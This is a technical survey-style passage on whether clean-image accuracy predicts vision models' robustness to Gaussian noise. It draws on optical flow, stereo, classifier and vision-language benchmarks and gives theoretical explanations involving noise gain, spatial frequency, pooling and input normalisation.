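|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.1–1.9 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 5.70 | 5.1–6.3 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 6.56 | 5.8–7.3 |
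| GMA | 0.91 | 2.81 | 1.9–3.7 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 4.70 | 3.8–5.6 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 1.33 | 0.3–2.4 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 7.43 | 6.0–8.9 |
| PWCNet | 2.29 | 2.79 | 0.5–5.1 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 2.22 | 1.9–6.4 |

MS-RAFT+ has the second-lowest clean error, but noise shifts its predictions more than four times as far as those of FlowNet2, which ranks sixth on clean images. The three oldest models (FlowNet2, SPyNet and PWCNet, from 2017 and 2018) have the smallest, third-smallest and fourth-smallest shifts.

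Spearman's rank correlation summarises such a comparison in one number. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the nine flow models, Σd² is 134, so the correlation is 1 − 804/720 = −0.12. It is also −0.12 for shot noise, −0.02 for speckle noise and −0.32 for impulse noise. A lower clean error is not associated with a smaller shift under any of the four noise types.

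Nine models are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval around −0.12 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. The result also depends on the measure. If models are ranked on both clean error and shift by the share of pixels that are off by more than one pixel, the correlation under Gaussian noise rises to 0.35.

SEA-RAFT, which does well on both measures, may also have had an advantage. According to the main text, none of the models was trained on Spring, but the appendix lists a version of SEA-RAFT made for that dataset. Without SEA-RAFT, the correlation falls to −0.48.

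### From prediction shift to true error

By the triangle inequality, a model's error under noise is at least the difference between its prediction shift and its clean error, and at most their sum. FlowNet2's error on the noisy frames is therefore at most 1.33 + 1.04 = 2.37 pixels, while MS-RAFT+'s is at least 5.70 − 0.64 = 5.06 pixels. So MS-RAFT+'s error is more than twice FlowNet2's on the noisy frames, although FlowNet2's error is 60% higher on the clean ones.

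The ranges are slightly approximate because the clean errors come from the original Spring benchmark, which averages over a somewhat different set of pixels. The ranges overlap for 18 of the 36 pairs of models, so the order of those pairs under noise is uncertain. Of the other 18 pairs, 10 keep their clean order and 8 reverse it. SEA-RAFT is in 6 of the 10 pairs that keep it.

Gaussian noise moved RAFT's prediction by more than one pixel in 28% of the image. The other 72% can contribute at most 0.72 pixels to the average shift of 7.43 pixels, so predictions in the affected part must have moved by at least 24 pixels on average. Shifts that large suggest wrong matches rather than a gradual loss of precision. For GMFlow, noise affected more of the image (58%), but predictions there moved by only about 8 pixels on average. Oei and colleagues suspect that GMFlow and FlowFormer are sensitive to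 noise because they search the whole of the other frame for a match.

### Stereo and scene flow

Stereo models estimate disparity, the horizontal distance between the positions of the same point in the left and right images. It is larger for closer objects, so a system can calculate depth from it. Oei and colleagues tested four networks trained on a synthetic dataset called Scene Flow. These are the results for impulse noise:

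| Stereo model | Clean disparity error (pixels) | Prediction shift under impulse noise (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ACVNet | 1.5 | 53 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 3.0 | 21 |
| LEAStereo | 3.9 | 85 |
| GANet | 4.6 | 39 |

ACVNet has half of RAFT-Stereo's error on clean images, but its shift is two and a half times as large. Under noise, the same bounds used for optical flow put ACVNet's error at 51 pixels or more and RAFT-Stereo's at 25 or less, so RAFT-Stereo becomes the more accurate model.

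Oei and colleagues also tested a version of LEAStereo trained on the real driving images of KITTI. Its clean error on Spring was higher, at 6.2 pixels, but its output was far more stable under corruption. The median shift over the 20 corruptions was about 7 pixels for both versions, but the standard deviation was 31 pixels for the Scene Flow version and 5 for the KITTI version. Given that small standard deviation, no single corruption can have shifted the KITTI version's output by more than about 35 pixels, whereas Gaussian noise alone shifted the Scene Flow version's output by 81. Both versions have the same network design, so the difference in stability comes from training.

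RobustSpring includes two scene flow models, which estimate motion in three dimensions. The models, M-FUSE and RAFT-3D, have almost the same optical flow error on clean images (2.52 and 2.53 pixels). Gaussian noise changed M-FUSE's flow more on average, by 6.5 pixels compared with 5.3 for RAFT-3D. But it changed the flow by more than one pixel at 43% of pixels for RAFT-3D and only 29% for M-FUSE. Clean error could not have predicted which model noise would affect more, and the answer depends on whether we measure the average change or the share of pixels that change by more than one pixel.

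### Regression tests in which the ranking mostly holds

Clean accuracy predicts stability much better when RobustSpring's 20 corruptions are taken together. Oei and colleagues call the trend weak and nonlinear, but the rank correlation between clean error and average shift is 0.78. Rain and snow strongly affect the average shift, making up 74% of it for FlowNet2, but they do not explain the correlation, which is also 0.78 when the average is replaced with the median, which ignores such extremes.

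The correlation is 0.86 for increased brightness and about 0.80 for defocus blur, so noise is an exception to the general trend. JPEG compression is another exception, with a correlation of zero. SEA-RAFT, the most accurate model on clean frames, had the largest shift of the nine models under compression.

Clean accuracy is also a better guide to accuracy under noise in other regression tasks. For the six depth models tested on KITTI-C, the rank correlation between clean error and error under Gaussian noise is 0.75. OpenDepth was the most accurate in both conditions, while DepthPro dropped from second place to fourth. In the PoseBench keypoint tests, the four networks compared on COCO, OCHuman and the animal images kept their clean-image ranking under Gaussian noise.

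Those four keypoint networks are two designs in two sizes each, and the larger version of each was better with and without noise. Their clean scores on COCO ranged from 71.8 to 78.2, so they could differ somewhat in sensitivity to noise without changing rank.

### Classification: thousands of models and one line

Research on classifiers covers many more models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on images that differed in some way, such as images from another source or with fog added.

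The accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which converts each percentage to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

On this scale, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 790 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with artificial fog, R² was 0.99. Changing the training time, the amount of training data or settings such as network depth moved models along the line but rarely off it. The same pattern appeared in object pose estimation, a regression task, where R² was 0.975 for 39 models tested on objects in front of unfamiliar background textures.

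White Gaussian noise was one of the worst exceptions. Miller and colleagues report an R² of only 0.44 for CIFAR-10 models. Among models with the same clean accuracy, the standard deviation of accuracy on corrupted images (on the probit scale) is √(1 − R²) times its value among all models. This ratio is 10% for fog, where clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy on corrupted images, but 75% for white noise, where models with equal clean accuracy still differ considerably.

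### Why white noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the exception with a simple model of the data, in which two classes of images have averages μ and −μ. Individual images vary around these averages with covariance Σ, a table of how much each pixel varies and how strongly pixels vary together. Within a class, a linear classifier's score w·x has standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw), so its sign gives the right class with probability Φ(w·μ/s), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. On the probit scale, the classifier's clean accuracy is w·μ/s.

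White noise adds σ²|w|² to the variance of the score. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

w·μ / √(s² + σ²|w|²) = (clean value) / √(1 + σ²|w|²/s²)

The length |w| is the classifier's noise gain. Two classifiers can have the same clean accuracy but different ratios |w|/s. Noise then reduces their accuracy by different amounts, so they cannot both lie on one line that predicts noisy accuracy from clean accuracy.

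Suppose the noise covariance is a constant k times the image covariance. The variance of the score becomes (1 + k)s², so the noise divides every classifier's clean value by the same factor, √(1 + k), and all the models lie exactly on a line.

For example, suppose classifier A relies on a coarse feature, such as overall brightness, which differs from zero by 2 on average in each class and has a standard deviation of 1. Classifier B relies on a fine feature, such as a faint texture, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a clean value of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. White noise that adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature has very different effects:

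| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with white noise | Accuracy with noise matched to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coarse feature) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| B (fine feature) | 97.7% | 65% | 96.3% |

The matched noise here has 25% of the data's variance in each feature, so it is as strong as the white noise in the coarse feature and much weaker in the fine one. Photographs resemble this example because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of a photograph's variation is in large, smooth areas and little is in fine detail. White noise is equally strong in both.

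To test the explanation, Miller and colleagues added either white Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images to the CIFAR-10 test set, keeping the magnitudes similar. For the same collection of models, R² was 0.44 with the white noise and 0.93 with the covariance-matched noise. This supports the explanation, although most of the models were not linear and covariance does not account for the remaining scatter.

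The experiment also suggests that the line would be weak for many real cameras. In finished phone pictures, noise is correlated across only a few pixels, so it is much closer to white noise than to the broad, smooth variation of a photograph.

Miller and colleagues found more linear trends on ImageNet-C than on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but do not know why. ImageNet's photographs are larger and the models used on it are different, so the R² of 0.44 doesn't apply to every collection of classifiers.

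### Checking the line without correct answers

A user with unlabeled noisy images can still find out whether clean accuracy is a usable guide. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, counted how often pairs of neural networks chose the same label, which can be done without knowing the correct labels. When agreement on the changed images was a linear function of agreement on the clean ones, accuracy on the changed images was nearly the same linear function of accuracy on the clean ones.

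For CIFAR-10 with fog, R² was 0.996 for agreement and 0.995 for accuracy. For cancer tissue images from a new hospital, where clean accuracy is a poor guide, R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy. The user can therefore plot the agreement between several candidate models and trust the clean ranking only if the points form a line.

The method also estimates each network's accuracy on the changed images. Where the linear relationship held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by no more than two percentage points on average. Their evidence is limited to classifiers. For regression, the natural substitute for agreement would be the distance between two models' outputs, but models with the same bias would produce similar outputs and still be wrong.

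### Nine networks reading Tamil characters

*uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, October 2026) includes a much more extreme case than the CIFAR-10 results. The researchers tested nine networks on a benchmark of 90,950 images of handwritten Tamil characters in 156 classes. They started all nine from weights trained on ImageNet and trained them further with identical settings. They used each image for testing in exactly one of five rounds of training and testing.

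The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 30 grey levels, or 0.118 on the 0–1 scale. The noise level is almost the same as in RobustSpring.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% |
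| VGG16-BN | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% |

The clean scores are within 2.1 percentage points of each other, while the noisy scores range from 97.8% to 0.7%. The lowest score is MnasNet's, and random guessing among 156 classes would give 0.6%, so its output under noise is practically useless. SqueezeNet has the lowest clean accuracy but outperforms five of the other networks under noise. The rank correlation between clean and noisy accuracy is 0.13.

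The ranking on clean images is partly due to chance. The top three networks score within 0.1 points of each other, which is less than the typical variation between the five rounds.

MnasNet also fails at much lower noise levels. Preethi and colleagues tested it at σ = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 grey levels, and its accuracy averaged 0.8%. Even if it got every answer wrong at the other four levels, its accuracy at σ = 10 (0.04 on the 0–1 scale) was at most about 4%. A camera can produce that much noise in dim light.

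A network's ranking under noise is a poor predictor of its ranking under other corruptions. ConvNeXt and MnasNet had nearly the same average accuracy on blurred characters (42% and 41%). With reduced contrast, ConvNeXt had the lowest accuracy of all nine networks, at 62%, compared with 97% for EfficientNet.

These results may exaggerate what would happen with photographs. An image of an isolated character is mostly blank background, so the networks were trained on little fine texture, and noise adds texture everywhere. Preethi and colleagues also added the noise at the original 64 × 64 size and then enlarged the images to 224 × 224, which makes the noise harder to average away. Still, the benchmark shows that nearly equal clean scores and identical training settings do not guarantee similar results under noise.

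### Ten vision-language models

Another October 2026 study, *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues), found the opposite pattern. It tested ten commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on computer-drawn scenes such as stacks of blocks, gear trains and clock faces. Some answers were numbers, but the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, so the results are closer to classification than to regression.

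The researchers added Gaussian noise of σ = 15, 25 and 40 grey levels to 680 images and asked five questions about each image. The noise was the same in all three colour channels, so it changed brightness but not colour. Each image had the same noise pattern at every level, and only the strength changed. Before the test, they inspected examples of all 34 kinds of scene at each level and judged that a person could still read the necessary information.

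| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 34.4% |

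The six highest-ranked models keep their order, and the only change is that DeepSeek falls from seventh place to ninth. The rank correlation is 0.96.

Yet Jawaid and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to noise does not track clean accuracy, and their data also support this. Gemini and Claude Opus are the two most accurate models on clean images, but one loses 0.1 points and the other about 6, the largest loss of any model. The ranking stays the same because the losses are small compared with the 25-point range of clean scores, but the gap between Gemini and Claude Opus grows from 1.7 points to 7.8.

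At σ = 40, or 0.157, the noise was stronger than the noise that reduced MnasNet to guessing. The effect of the same σ can vary greatly between tasks, depending on the images and the models.

### When clean accuracy is informative

The weak-noise formula shows how these opposite results can arise. A model with clean RMSE c and noise gain G has a mean squared error of about c² + G²σ² under noise. Across a group of models, suppose that c² and G² are unrelated. The correlation between the models' clean and noisy mean squared errors is then

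1 / √(1 + q²), where q = σ² · (standard deviation of G²) / (standard deviation of c²)

Here q is the ratio of the models' spread in noise-added error to their spread in clean error. If q is small, the clean ranking mostly holds. Because q grows with the square of σ, the correlation falls quickly as noise increases. For a group of models with q = 1 at σ = 0.04, the correlation is 0.97 at σ = 0.02, 0.71 at σ = 0.04 and 0.24 at σ = 0.08. If the more accurate models also tend to have higher noise gains, the correlation is even lower and can become negative.

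The formula applies to regression, and only while the noise is weak, but the same comparison of spreads helps to explain the classification results:

| Test | Noise level (σ) | Range of clean scores | Range of the effect of noise | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow, 9 models | 0.115 | Error of 0.4–4.2 pixels | Shift of 1.3–7.4 pixels | −0.12 |
| Tamil characters, 9 networks | 0.118 | 95.7–97.8% | Loss of 0–96 points | 0.13 |
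| Vision-language, 10 models | 0.157 | 38.7–64.1% | Loss of 0–6 points | 0.96 |

Clean accuracy is therefore most useful for ruling out clearly worse models when the expected noise is mild for the task. It is least useful for choosing among the top few models on a benchmark, because their clean errors are usually similar and even modest differences in noise gain can change their order.

The ranking on clean images is more likely to hold under noise when the models were trained similarly, but it can still change. The two versions of LEAStereo have the same network design, and their results show how much training data can matter. Design can also matter among networks trained with the same settings, as the Tamil networks show. The clean ranking is most trustworthy for models that share both design and training, such as two sizes of one keypoint network trained on the same images.

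## Why does clean accuracy reveal so little about noise sensitivity?

Suppose a camera has only two pixels, and a model uses them to estimate a quantity y, such as the brightness of a wall. In every clean image, both pixels equal y. A linear model multiplies the pixels by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its output is (w₁ + w₂)·y. Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error on clean images.

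If each pixel also has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the output has an error with standard deviation σ√(w₁² + w₂²). This depends on the size of the weights, which the clean error does not reveal:

| Weights | Clean error | RMSE under noise | RMSE at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0.71σ | 0.035 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | σ | 0.05 |
| (5, −4) | 0 | 6.4σ | 0.32 |

All three models would tie for first on a clean benchmark, but under noise the worst has nine times the error of the best. The model with weights (5, −4) averages the two pixels and adds 4.5 times their difference. That difference is always zero in clean images, so no clean test, however large, can measure how the model responds to it.

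In real images, neighbouring pixels differ slightly. Suppose their average still equals y, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.002, or half a grey level. The (5, −4) model then has a clean RMSE of 0.009, which could easily go unnoticed among other errors. With noise at σ = 0.05, its RMSE is still 0.32.

### Directions in which clean images barely vary

The difference between the two pixels is an example of a direction, a pattern that can be added to an image in any amount. An image with d pixel values has d independent directions, and clean images vary much more in some than in others. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 images contain 90% of the variance. White noise has the same variance in every direction, so 97% of its energy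 goes into the other 2,974, where clean images provide little information about how a model responds.

Training doesn't necessarily remove the response in these directions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the two-pixel example it always changes both weights by the same amount, because the pixels are always equal. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (½, ½), but starting from (4.5, −4.5), it ends at (5, −4). He, Tsai and Ward (2022) show in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* that, for linear regression in general, the weight for a direction keeps its initial value if the training data do not vary in that direction.

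Slight variation in the data helps only a little. If the data have a small standard deviation s in some direction, a single set of weights fits best, but with N training images the unwanted weight in that direction can still be around 1/(s√N). For s = 0.001, keeping it below about 1 would take roughly a million images. Gradient descent is also slow here, taking time proportional to 1/s². In experiments by He and colleagues, nonlinear networks needed even more data than linear ones.

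Melamed and colleagues prove a related result for a small nonlinear classifier. Its units output zero for negative inputs, and only its first layer is trained. If p is the share of units that are active for a given image, and q is the share of directions in which the training data do not vary, then with high probability the gradient in those directions has a length of at least √(pq/2). With half the units active and q = 0.97, this lower bound is about 0.49.

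A gradient of this length matters more for adversarial perturbations than for random noise. With this gradient, random noise at σ = 0.1 scatters the output by about 0.05, which is small for a classifier whose scores are around 1 or more. The theorem also requires directions in which the data don't vary at all, but real images vary at least a little in every direction.

Melamed and colleagues show that penalizing large weights or starting with smaller ones makes their network less sensitive. The penalty does the same in the two-pixel example. The sum of squared weights is 41 for (5, −4) and 0.5 for (½, ½), the smallest value for any pair that adds up to 1. A penalty can therefore distinguish between models with the same clean error.

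Even the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, can affect noise sensitivity. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a widespread problem in which models that do equally well on ordinary test data differ on stress tests because of such arbitrary choices. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) trained one network five times to classify cat and dog breeds, with a different seed each time. Its accuracy averaged 92.6% on clean images and 58.1% on noisy ones, while the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

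### Natural images and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A cloudless sky consists of low frequencies, and gravel or fabric contains many high ones. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies, and each pattern is a direction in the sense used above. In a two-pixel image, the average of the pixels is the low frequency and their difference is the high one.

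Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while white noise has equal energy at all frequencies. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) reports that the signal-to-noise ratio falls with frequency roughly as a power law. It also reports that models trained on low-frequency content were more robust than those trained on high-frequency content.

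In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always with the same total strength, and recorded each classifier's error rate at each frequency. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and an ImageNet classifier behaved similarly.

Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only low frequencies were left, though the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% when only high frequencies were left, though the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. High frequencies can therefore improve clean accuracy, unlike the pixel difference in the two-pixel example, which contains no information about y. Clean accuracy does not show whether a network responds strongly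 to fine patterns because they help it classify images or because nothing in training discouraged that response.

To test whether frequency is a cause, Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Removing high frequencies improved its accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies. Removing low frequencies reduced accuracy on every corruption, most on the high-frequency ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models because the researchers controlled which frequencies reached the classifier.

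However, two corruptions with the same frequency content can affect a model very differently. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average frequency content as fog and trained a classifier on it. Its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The difference is probably because fog, unlike random noise, depends on the image.

### A study of 1,174 classifiers

Kim and colleagues looked for design choices associated with low noise sensitivity. They tested all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public software library, on ImageNet photographs with and without Gaussian noise. The noise ranged from σ = 0.2 to 0.44, which is stronger than level 3 of ImageNet-C and far stronger than ordinary camera noise.

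They ranked the models by accuracy in both conditions and used the change in rank as their measure of robustness. Their reasoning resembles the calculation of where two error curves cross. If accuracy falls in proportion to the noise, a model with lower clean accuracy overtakes another at the noise level

(p₁ − p₂) / (r₁ − r₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two clean accuracies and r₁ and r₂ are the losses per unit of noise. A model's gain in rank counts how many others it overtakes, minus those that overtake it.

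Four design choices were associated with a better change in rank: a larger kernel in the first layer, a lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and the image preprocessing used by many models trained on labelled images instead of that used by CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions.

For the first two choices, the main evidence comes from vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, so the patch size is the kernel size of the first layer, or stem. The table compares four versions of one medium-sized transformer, all trained on ImageNet with the same recipe:

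| Patch size | Image size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Rank, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 224 | 79.2% | 62.2% | 862 → 487 |
| 32 | 224 | 74.9% | 58.4% | 1,075 → 569 |
| 16 | 384 | 81.1% | 60.2% | 676 → 524 |
| 32 | 384 | 78.8% | 59.7% | 893 → 539 |

With 32-pixel patches and 224-pixel images, the model gains 506 places in rank, but its accuracy under noise is almost four percentage points lower than with 16-pixel patches. In all nine comparisons where only the patch size differs, the model with larger patches has the better change in rank but the lower accuracy under noise. It loses fewer percentage points of accuracy in only four of the nine.

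A change in rank can be misleading because a model near the bottom has more room to rise. Someone who needs one of these transformers for noisy images should choose one with smaller patches, despite its worse change in rank.

The evidence that lower resolution helps under noise is stronger. In 12 comparisons where only the resolution differs, the lower-resolution model is always less accurate on clean images, but in nine of them it is more accurate under noise. Among medium-sized models, the largest reversal is in the original vision transformer. Its 384-pixel version is more accurate than the lower-resolution version on clean images (84.2% versus 81.8%) but less accurate under noise (54.9% versus 60.9%).

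These comparisons are correlational, although matching the models removes many other differences. Kim and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from scratch on five smaller datasets of pets, objects, aircraft, birds and cars. They varied the stem kernel size or the resolution, repeated each run with five seeds, and tested with noise of σ = 0.1 to 0.22. Larger kernels and lower resolutions improved accuracy under noise. Because the researchers set these design choices themselves, the results are causal evidence for that network and training method.

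### What the theorems on kernels and resolution assume

If a kernel averages k × k pixels with independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the result is σ²/k², so doubling k from 16 to 32 cuts the variance to a quarter. Kim and colleagues' first theorem extends this 1/k² limit on the noise remaining after the stem to any low-pass kernel, meaning one that suppresses high frequencies more strongly as k grows.

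The second theorem applies the same calculation to resizing. If software smooths an image before shrinking it by a factor s, the noise variance in each new pixel falls roughly as 1/s². Going from 384 to 224 pixels gives s = 1.71, so the variance falls to 34% of its original value and σ to 58%.

Trained kernels are not necessarily low-pass. A kernel of any size that copies one pixel and ignores the rest leaves the noise variance at σ², and an edge detector that subtracts neighbouring pixels can increase it. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption on two standard smoothing filters, but not on the kernels of trained networks. The result for resizing also requires the noise to be in the image before the software shrinks it. This is true of camera noise, but it is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the noise was added before or after resizing.

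Reducing the noise in each patch does not necessarily reduce the noise in the network's output. A 224 × 224 image can be divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels or 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. If the stem averages each patch, the noise variance is σ²/256 for the smaller patches and σ²/1,024 for the larger ones. If the rest of the network then averages all the patches, the variance is σ²/50,176 in both cases. Larger patches help only if later layers would otherwise fail to average out the noise.

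### Average and max pooling

Pooling layers shrink the data inside a network by combining neighbouring values. Average pooling takes their mean, while max pooling keeps only the largest. Noise makes some values too high and others too low, and max pooling tends to select one that is too high.

The third theorem by Kim and colleagues compares the errors of average and max pooling. For four equal values with independent noise of standard deviation σ, average pooling has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.25σ². Max pooling raises the result by 1.03σ on average and has a mean squared error of 1.55σ². With nine equal values, the mean squared error is 0.11σ² for average pooling and 2.56σ² for max pooling, a ratio of 23. If one value is much larger than the rest, max pooling almost always selects it, and its error falls to σ².

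The theorem assumes that the noise is independent across the values in the pooling window. In a real network, earlier layers have already mixed the pixels, so the noise is partly correlated and averaging removes less of it. The theorem also compares each method only with its own noise-free output, so it does not show which output is more useful for the task.

The training experiments fill part of this gap. Kim and colleagues trained a variant called ResNet-50-D with either type of pooling in the stem, again with five seeds:

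| Images | Clean accuracy, max → average pooling | Accuracy with noise, max → average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3% → 84.8% | 47.8% → 53.6% |
| Objects | 80.5% → 81.6% | 59.8% → 61.6% |
| Aircraft | 68.8% → 69.6% | 31.5% → 44.8% |
| Birds | 67.3% → 65.9% | 26.0% → 31.1% |
| Cars | 84.8% → 83.2% | 54.8% → 55.3% |

Compared with max pooling, average pooling changed clean accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction, but it raised accuracy under noise on all five datasets, by up to 13 points. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose max pooling for the bird and car datasets.

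Stem width matters in a ResNet, as well as pooling. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-S use the same pooling but differ in the number of channels in the stem. On noisy aircraft images, the model with the wider stem scored 5.5% and the one with the narrower stem scored 26.1%. None of the theorems explains this difference.

### Input normalisation

Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. CLIP models divide by about 0.27, while many other vision transformers divide by 0.5. Dividing by a smaller number makes the same pixel noise larger when it reaches the first layer.

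The fourth theorem expresses this through a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. If the network's limit is L and the smallest divisor is m, the limit for the whole system is L/m. The smallest CLIP divisor is 0.261, so the limit is 1.91 times as high as with a divisor of 0.5.

To test the effect, Kim and colleagues took pretrained transformers and trained them further on the pet images with different divisors. The table shows accuracy without and with noise:

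| Pretrained network | CLIP divisors (about 0.27) | Inception divisors (0.5) | ImageNet divisors (about 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's weights | 91.9% → 70.2% | 93.2% → 77.3% | 90.7% → 58.4% |
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 90.5% → 54.0% | 92.8% → 75.6% | 89.5% → 51.4% |
| Trained on labelled ImageNet images | 94.9% → 88.2% | 94.4% → 89.2% | 94.9% → 87.9% |

Changing the divisors affected the CLIP networks by up to 24 percentage points under noise, but the Lipschitz bound is a weak explanation. Dividing by a constant scales the picture and the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A network could also cancel the change by learning larger or smaller first-layer weights, whereas the theorem assumes the same Lipschitz constant L with both sets of divisors. The theorem also limits only the worst possible change, while the test measures the effect of random noise.

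The preprocessing also accounts for only part of the gap. With identical Inception divisors, the network trained on labelled images still leads the two CLIP networks by 12 and 14 points. Kim and colleagues looked for other causes by replacing parts of a CLIP network with weights from a network trained on labelled images, but the gains were smaller and inconsistent. An extra normalisation layer found only in CLIP networks does not explain the gap either, since adding it to another transformer improved that transformer's accuracy under noise.

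CLIP models are also not always worse in absolute terms. On noisy ImageNet photographs, all four CLIP models in one comparison scored between 67% and 71%, higher than two of the four models trained on labelled images. Their changes in rank look poor partly because they ranked near the top on clean images.

### Do accurate models depend on fine detail?

One explanation for noise sensitivity is that accurate models rely on fine detail, which noise destroys. For example, suppose a network estimates the steering angle from the general layout of the road with an error of 2°, and from fine detail, such as distant lane markings, with an independent error of 1°. On clean images, the best combination of the two estimates weights the layout 20% and the detail 80%, with an error of 0.9°.

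If noise raises the error from fine detail to 5° and leaves the layout estimate unchanged, a network that keeps its weights will have an error of 4.0°, twice that of a model that never used the detail. With weights chosen for this noise level, its error would be 1.9°. So only about 1° of the increase comes from losing the detail, and the other 2° comes from still weighting it as heavily as before.

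Accuracy does not appear to require such reliance, since more accurate models are not consistently more sensitive to noise. Across the nine optical flow models tested by Oei and colleagues, clean error and prediction shift are almost unrelated, and SEA-RAFT, the most accurate, is among the most stable. These results do not support their suggestion that more accurate flow models are generally more sensitive because precise motion estimates require attention to detail. Among the classifiers, too, the transformer with the finer patches was more accurate on clean images and lost fewer percentage points under noise in both comparisons of 8-pixel and 16-pixel patches.

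The original vision transformer fits the explanation better because of its large reversal between resolutions. Reliance on fine detail is therefore a plausible cause in some models, but high clean accuracy does not require high noise sensitivity. The (½, ½) model, for example, has both the lowest clean error and the lowest noise gain possible on its task.

### Matching and refinement in optical flow

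Oei and colleagues also offer explanations based on network design. They suspect that whole-frame matching makes GMFlow and FlowFormer more sensitive to noise, which is plausible because a larger search area contains more places where noise can produce a false match. They suggest that refining the estimate in several stages may help keep the sensitivity of SEA-RAFT and FlowNet2 low.

They did not test either idea by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a model and measuring the effect. The nine models differ in many ways, including their training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one part. RAFT is also a counterexample to the idea about refinement. It improves its estimate step by step, but it had the largest shift of all nine models under Gaussian noise, while SEA-RAFT, a revised version of it, had one of the smallest.

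### From classification to regression

Most of these experiments used classifiers, but the causes should also apply to regression. The two-pixel model is a regression model, and the linear analysis by He and colleagues uses squared error. Kernels, pooling and normalisation act near the input, before the final layers produce a label or a number.

The bias from max pooling could be more harmful in regression than in classification. If noise raises all class scores by the same amount, a classifier's label does not change because the highest score is still the highest. A regression model does not choose its output by comparing scores, so an upward shift in its features can directly change the predicted distance or angle.

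The advice to use coarser patches or lower resolution is harder to apply to regression, because many regression tasks depend on exact positions. If an image with white noise contains an object whose edges are about one pixel wide, averaging blocks of s × s pixels leaves 1/s as many edge pixels, and each changes 1/s as fast when the object moves. The noise's standard deviation also falls from σ to σ/s. Together, these changes multiply the Cramér–Rao bound on the position's standard error by √s. Shrinking the image from 384 to 224 pixels per side therefore worsens the best possible precision by about 31%.

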